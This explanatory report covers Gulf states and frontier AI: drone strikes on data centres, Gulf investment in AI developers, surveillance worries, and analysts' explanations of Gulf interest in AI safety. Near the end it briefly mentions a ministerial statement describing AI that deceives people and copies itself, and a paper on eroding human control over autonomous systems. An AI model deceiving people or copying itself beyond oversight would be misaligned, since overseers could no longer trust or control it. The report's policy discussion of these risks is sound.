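On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that the strikes disrupted roughly 60 cloud services.

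Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can carry on if one fails. Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of them at once. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, judged this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that Amazon urged customers to move critical work out of the region.

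Iran struck Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again on 21 July. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the company's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon declined to comment, but satellite images showed extensive damage at the site, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent.

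Iran justified the July attack by saying that Amazon served American military intelligence. Early in the war, the Guards had published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The United States attacked an Iranian data centre in turn. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that the same building can hold military and commercial data, so an enemy can plausibly treat it as a military target. An enemy could treat a Gulf site the same way if it ran frontier models for both the US armed forces and local hospitals.

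The attacks on Bahrain continued into November. On the 18th, the UAE's foreign ministry condemned another one, according to Gulf News' *UAE strongly condemns renewed Iranian attack on Bahrain*. The ministry did not mention data centres.

### Did the war change the building plans?

Builders have kept going, but at a higher cost. Insurance prices rose sharply, and some insurers refused to cover certain risks. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that "some clients" were reconsidering whether to go ahead.

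Before the war, speed was one of the UAE's main attractions. Connecting a 100-megawatt data centre there took about 22 months, compared with two years in the United States, according to a model cited by Just Security. The model's wartime scenario adds a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs apart from computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of capital spending each year. Under those assumptions, a UAE data centre would probably earn less than an American one. For the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year.

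Companies and officials have tried to reassure investors. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quotes speakers at a June forum saying that the major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. The speakers have been mostly right so far, though many of those companies had already committed themselves before the war.

The plan for the Abu Dhabi campus seems to be changing. Reuters, citing six people who knew about the project, reported that planners might split it up (carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The original site covers 26 square kilometres near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. The first gigawatt is likely to go ahead there with extra protection, while the other four would probably be spread around the country.

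Planners were considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling systems. They might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review", which does not contradict the report.

If ministries and hospitals hand routine decisions to AI agents, as the UAE government plans to do in half of its operations, they will depend on the data centres that run those agents. A missile strike on a data centre could then interrupt many of their services at once. The strike would not be a catastrophe in the sense of mass death, and a model cannot do harm on servers that no longer work.

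Spreading the campus across several sites would reduce this danger but could make theft easier. To keep a model running when one site goes down, a developer needs copies of the weights at the others. Each copy needs the same protection, because a thief can target the least secure site.

### Could AI strengthen governments that face no elections?

None of the three states holds elections that could remove its government. The concern is that AI will make such governments more secure by replacing people whose cooperation they now need. A security service can record every phone call in a country, but it has never had enough officers to listen to them all, and some officers refuse orders or leak information. A language model that understands Gulf dialects could read or listen to everything and identify the government's critics.

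Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related argument before he sought Gulf money. He wrote that democracies needed to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

There are well-documented cases of surveillance by Gulf governments or people working for them:

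- In 2016, researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto found that someone had tried to put commercial spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist. They suspected the UAE government. A court there later sentenced him to ten years in prison.
- In 2019, The New York Times reported that American officials believed the Emirati government was using the chat app ToTok to spy on its users. The Associated Press found that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder. ToTok's co-creator denied that it was a spying tool.
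- In 2021, three former members of the US military or intelligence services agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking work for an Emirati company.
- In 2022, an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. He had passed on information about accounts that criticised the Saudi government.

None of these cases required frontier AI. In them, the UAE and Saudi Arabia used, or appear to have used, technology against critics, so it would be naive to assume they won't use better tools. But the cases are not evidence that either government is using an OpenAI or Anthropic model this way.

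The main reply is that Americans will stay in charge. According to The New Arab, the Trump administration promised in 2025 that US firms would run the Emirati-built data centres and sell "American-managed" cloud services from them. Developers also have usage policies, and an operator that catches a ministry using a model to track dissidents can close the account.

This protection depends on who controls each site, and CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* found that the Saudi and Emirati partnerships vary significantly in how much operational control the United States has. An American company in Abu Dhabi must also obey Emirati law, and might find it hard to refuse a security agency's request. Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies have been able to buy advanced chips without a licence. They could run an open-weight model on those chips without an American operator, although they would still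 lack access to the strongest closed models.

A War on the Rocks article proposed firmer terms for the Gulf deals: human rights standards, clauses that withdraw access after a violation, and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware that would let a model run without exposing its weights. The chip deals have no known human rights conditions. As with safety terms, strict conditions might push these governments towards Chinese suppliers, who would probably ask for even less.

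### Which frontier developers do Gulf investors own?

Gulf funds rarely disclose how much they put into a developer. For most of the investments below, only the total raised in the round is known.

| Investor | Developer | First known investment | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | October 2024 | Part of a $6.6 billion round |
| MGX (UAE) | xAI | December 2024 | Part of a $6 billion round |
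| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | February 2026 | Part of a $30 billion round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 | Part of a $6 billion round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | Part of a $13 billion round |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion, now SpaceX shares |

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain, has no known direct stake in any of the three developers, but it owns a minority stake in Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company that invested in xAI in December 2024.

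The Gulf investors' shareholdings are probably small. Anthropic's September 2025 round valued the company at $183 billion, so even an investor that bought the whole round would have owned about 7%. Humain's $3 billion investment now amounts to well under 1% of SpaceX.

MGX owns shares in OpenAI. In January 2025 it also joined the Stargate Project, OpenAI's plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*.

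### Why did Anthropic take Gulf money?

Anthropic had been more selective than its rivals. In 2024 it turned down Saudi money because of national security concerns, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. But it already had an Emirati shareholder. That March, a company owned by the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala had bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

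In a July 2025 memo that WIRED obtained, Amodei told staff that he had changed his policy and that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a very hard principle for a business to follow.

His main reason was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money, according to *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All*. The safety argument is that a careful company has to keep up with its rivals to influence them. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all accept the money, none gains much on the others.

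Amodei limited Anthropic to seeking a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" so that foreign investors would not gain leverage, Benzinga reported. He recognised that the hope of more money in later rounds could still give investors some soft power. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making other concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

### Could a Gulf investor demand safety terms?

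It is unclear whether any Gulf investor has asked a developer for safety terms, such as outside testing or the right to see the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Investment contracts are usually private, so an investor could have asked for such terms and got them without the public knowing.

Gulf shareholders could not impose such terms on Anthropic by voting. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The same rules also prevent a Gulf fund from voting down costly safety measures.

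An investor has more influence before it pays. In 2025, a fund offering several billion dollars could have made outside testing a condition, and Anthropic might have agreed easily, since it already supported such tests. That opportunity has shrunk, since Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private share sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). But it has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, so it may need large investors again (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*).

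Abu Dhabi may have more influence over OpenAI through data centers than through shares. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, which is building the Stargate UAE cluster that OpenAI plans to use. Even without a vote at OpenAI, G42 could ask to see safety test results before OpenAI runs a new model there.

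## How do analysts explain the Gulf's interest in AI safety?

Analysts offer five main explanations: a wish for international standing, access to American chips, balance between Washington and Beijing, a different idea of which risks matter, and real concern about catastrophe. Most of these analysts write about Gulf AI policy or diplomacy in general, particularly the UAE's, so applying their explanations to safety requires inference.

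The explanations can all be partly true, but each predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | Effort goes into visible events and titles, and fades when attention moves on | Useful safety work that nobody publicises |
| Access to chips | Safety activity follows licence talks and covers what Washington asks for | Work on dangers that Washington has not raised |
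| Balance | Governments join American, Chinese and other forums alike | Leaving a forum to please one side |
| Different risks | Money and rules go to dependence, weapons and unrest | Rules on dangerous capabilities or loss of control |
| Real concern | Costly steps that no partner demanded | Neglect of cheap steps against catastrophic risk |

### Standing

In *The UAE Transforming into a Middle Power Through Effective Strategies*, the Emirati scholar Ebtesam Al-Ketbi (2026) describes how the UAE went from a marginal role in world affairs to being a "middle power" in less than two decades. She argues that territory and population are poor measures of a state's influence, and that the UAE has made up for its small size partly with advanced technology. It also seeks a place in important international groups. She writes about Emirati diplomacy as a whole, but the UAE's signing of every AI summit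 declaration fits the pattern.

The UAE government gives much the same explanation in *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which says the country aims to lead global efforts in AI governance, "enhancing its influence on the global stage". *A Technological Transition in Foreign Policy*, by the Iranian scholars Bahramipour, Rezaeipanah and Pourramezan, also describes AI governance as a key tool for raising the UAE's geopolitical role. Since the government and scholars from a hostile state agree on this motive, it is probably at least part of the truth.

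After the Bletchley summit, Eric Xing, the president of Abu Dhabi's AI university, welcomed the Gulf's invitation as recognition that the region was a "contributor" to AI and not just a consumer (Arab News, *Experts hail Gulf involvement in groundbreaking AI agreement*, 2023). In the same interview he warned against overplaying the fear of AI, and he did not share the worry that had led Britain to hold the summit.

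The Gulf Research Center, a regional think tank, writes that Gulf states are moving from participation to "agenda-shaping", citing the UAE's role in AI. Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States* adds that they compete with each other for status within the region. This could help explain why Riyadh runs its own Global AI Summit while the UAE prepares to host the international one in 2028. Unlike the UAE, Saudi Arabia is also a full member of the G20, where it has presented the views of non-Western members on AI governance, according to Soliman.

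*The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, a more critical piece from Tech Policy Press, argues that Gulf states use culture, investment and sport to distract from their poor human rights records. Safety diplomacy could serve the same purpose.

Standing does not explain Qatar very well. It seeks influence too, mostly through mediation, but it joined none of the four summit declarations.

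### Access to chips

Jawaher Almheiri, the Emirati commercial attaché in Washington, has come closest to stating this explanation officially. She wrote in July 2026 that the UAE was "all in on the United States" in AI and that trust could only be built "transaction by transaction, agreement by agreement, year by year". Her evidence of success included the arrival of advanced American chips that May.

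Al-Ketbi explains that the UAE needed that trust because it depended on foreign chips. This dependence limited its room for manoeuvre between the great powers, so it eventually decided to side with the United States on AI.

G42 published its safety framework three weeks after the Biden administration announced its chip quotas, which fits this explanation. But the framework also came only days before a deadline G42 had accepted in Seoul, so G42 would probably have published it then even without the quotas.

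A desire for chips explains the content of G42's safety policy less well. The policy sets a threshold for AI help with biological weapons, a risk that no known condition on chip access covers. A company interested only in chips could have written about data centre security and left biology out, though G42 may have hoped that a broader policy would impress Microsoft and US officials.

G42's exemption from chip licences is due to lapse in April 2027, which will provide a better test of the UAE's motives. If the UAE mainly wants access to chips, it should talk more about trust and security before then and less once the matter is settled. If it is mainly concerned about catastrophic risk, its safety work should increase as models become more dangerous, regardless of US chip policy.

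### Balance between Washington and Beijing

Scholars of international relations call this strategy hedging. A state keeps good relations with rival powers to avoid relying on any one of them. The UAE joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, in early 2024, and that September the United States named it a major defence partner. Al-Ketbi sees "no inherent contradiction" in Gulf countries taking part in competing initiatives, because they judge each one by their national interest.

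The Stimson Center, an American think tank that interviewed experts on the subject, gives an economic reason. The United States may be able to keep sea lanes open, but it cannot ensure the UAE's long-term prosperity by itself, and China is the UAE's largest trading partner.

AI summits suit a country that hedges between China and the United States, because both joined the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. Brijesh Singh of the technology company Wipro told Arab News that Gulf countries, as neutral parties, could help turn such discussions into practical methods.

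The three states do not all hedge in the same way. *Polycentric Power Plays* (Tran and Gulrez, 2026) uses official documents and case studies to compare China's AI diplomacy in the six Gulf monarchies. Some states depend heavily on Chinese infrastructure but adopt few Chinese ideas about how to govern it. Others keep Chinese participation separate and bring their regulations closer to Western ones. For a state in the second group, endorsing a British-led safety declaration would be an easy way to move closer to the West without cutting its Chinese ties.

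*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes choices by all three states that give them more options without making them technologically independent. The UAE accepted American conditions on G42's technology partnerships, but it also invested in the French developer Mistral and experimented with model designs derived from Alibaba's. Saudi Arabia kept Chinese links while working with American firms, and Qatar has concentrated on Arabic-language AI.

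Some Emiratis say the time for balancing is over. In i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground*, the analyst Obaid AlZaabi argues that the UAE has already chosen Washington. The UAE's entry into the US-led Pax Silica supports his view. But three months later Abu Dhabi's crown prince met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, and the UAE has also agreed large AI partnerships with France and Italy. It may have chosen the United States for chips while continuing to hedge in diplomacy, where hedging is less risky.

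The Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* (2026) found that balancing had given the UAE more strategic options but had also created uncertainty about supply chains and political trust. Liloia's *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI* (2025) described the country as using AI to make itself "indispensable – and untouchable" to allies and adversaries. The Iranian attacks of 2026 set back that plan, because hosting American data centres gave Iran more targets.

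### A different idea of risk

Gulf governments may be sincere about AI safety but mean something else by it. Several writers suggest that these governments worry more about dependence on foreign powers, economic decline, weapons and unrest than about AI that nobody can control.

Abdel-Hameed Nawar warns against dependence in Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, arguing that countries that don't help draft AI standards now will later have to import rules that ignore local priorities. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise treats the two countries' dominance as the main problem for other countries, and suggests national AI strategies as an answer.

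Dependence on oil gives the Gulf states another reason to fear being left behind in AI. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* describes AI as a hedge against the declining importance of oil, on which these states built their power. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) also presents Emirati AI policy as an attempt to guarantee a "post-oil future". A government that holds this view will regard a slowdown in AI as a danger in itself.

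Weapons are a more immediate worry in a region at war. Miller and Wright, in *US-China AI Competition in the Arab Gulf*, argue that military AI is a form of "technological statecraft", meaning that states use it to pursue foreign policy. The evidence that Gulf rulers fear unrest is more indirect. The UAE government promises in its policy on international AI to reject fanatical ideology, hate speech and sectarianism, which have long concerned Gulf rulers.

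*While the West debates AI regulation, the UAE is deploying it*, an opinion piece in Arabian Business, argues that the difference is cultural. It says Western debate frames AI through fear of job losses, misinformation and existential risk, while the UAE sees AI as a continuation of Arab mathematics and science. This overstates the contrast, since many American researchers and officials also dismiss existential risk, and some people in Abu Dhabi take loss of control seriously.

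This explanation fits the UAE's domestic rules fairly well, since they cover personal data and children's use of social media but not dangerous capabilities. It fits less well with the Seoul statement, in which Emirati and Saudi ministers endorsed a detailed description of AI that deceives people and copies itself.

### Real concern

The best evidence of concern comes from researchers rather than ministers. In April 2026 the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory published *Risks from Advanced AI and How to Govern Them*, a policy paper that lists the "potential erosion of human control over increasingly autonomous systems" among the risks. The paper argues that AI can make disasters larger and their likelihood and timing harder to predict. It recommends national rules with risk thresholds and prohibited uses, and a role for international treaties.

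This goes well beyond what Emirati officials usually say. But a policy paper costs little and does not bind the government.

*A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), a paper from Dubai's Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), also discusses frontier risk. It proposes a national AI safety institute and warns that the window for setting up adequate governance "is closing rapidly" as frontier capabilities advance. The UAE still has no known institute of this kind.

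The UAE's lack of an institute is evidence against strong concern in the government, because an institute would be cheap. But it also weakens other explanations, since an institute would have brought the UAE prestige and might have reassured Washington. The government may have found easier ways to get both.

Few analysts of Gulf diplomacy consider real concern about AI risk as a motive. This is weak evidence against that motive, because scholars of international relations mostly study power and interests and tend to find those motives.

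### What do people in the Gulf think about AI risk?

Gulf rulers have reasons to care about public opinion even without competitive elections. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest survey, questioning 1,001 to 1,098 people in each of 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025. It covered Saudi Arabia and the UAE but not Qatar.

According to KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 55% of respondents in Saudi Arabia and 53% in the UAE thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks for them personally, compared with 42% across all the countries surveyed. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the Emirati results, reports that 75% were still concerned about negative outcomes. While 68% considered current safeguards sufficient, only 41% were aware of any AI rules in their country, so many people seem to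 trust safeguards they know little about.

These answers are almost no evidence of what people think about catastrophic risk. The researchers asked about 13 possible harms, including hacking, job loss and inaccurate results, but not loss of control or mass death. The closest option was "manipulation or harmful use". They also randomly assigned each person to answer about AI in general, generative AI, medical AI or AI for hiring staff, and those asked about hiring had no reason to consider dangers such as pathogens.

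The summary calls the respondents "Emiratis", which is misleading because most UAE residents are foreigners. The researchers matched their samples to the population by age, gender and region, but not by nationality.

*Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey of 330 Saudis, found similar widespread concern about privacy, misinformation and unethical use, particularly in connection with job losses. A survey by the media research company CARMA found that excitement about AI in Saudi Arabia was 20 percentage points above the global average and fear 6 points below it, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. CARMA had only 300 Saudi respondents, which gives a margin of error of up to about 6 points, so chance could explain the difference in fear but not the difference in excitement.

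There is no known comparable survey of Qatar. Gallup has added questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, so better comparisons may follow.

### Why is motive hard to read from outside?

MBRSG's brief supports several explanations at once. It justified the proposed institute by the speed of frontier AI, the UAE's security obligations to the United States, the country's position as a "trusted partner to competing AI powers" and the chance to shape global norms. MBRSG was trying to persuade the government, so it had reason to include every argument that might work. The brief is therefore better evidence of what MBRSG thought officials wanted to hear than of what officials believe.

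Major decisions also rest with a few people who rarely have to explain them in public. Outsiders have no record of ministers defending a safety policy against critics in open parliamentary debate, so they rely mostly on speeches and announcements. Many of these are written for foreign investors and governments, which makes international standing and trade look important as motives.

People in the UAE could support the same AI safety policy for different reasons. Omar Al Olama may want international influence, a G42 executive may want chips, and a researcher at TRENDS may be worried about loss of control.

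No Gulf developer is known to have built a model so dangerous that releasing it would have been reckless, so no Gulf government has had to choose publicly between a valuable model and safety. That choice may be the most revealing test of a government's interest in AI safety.
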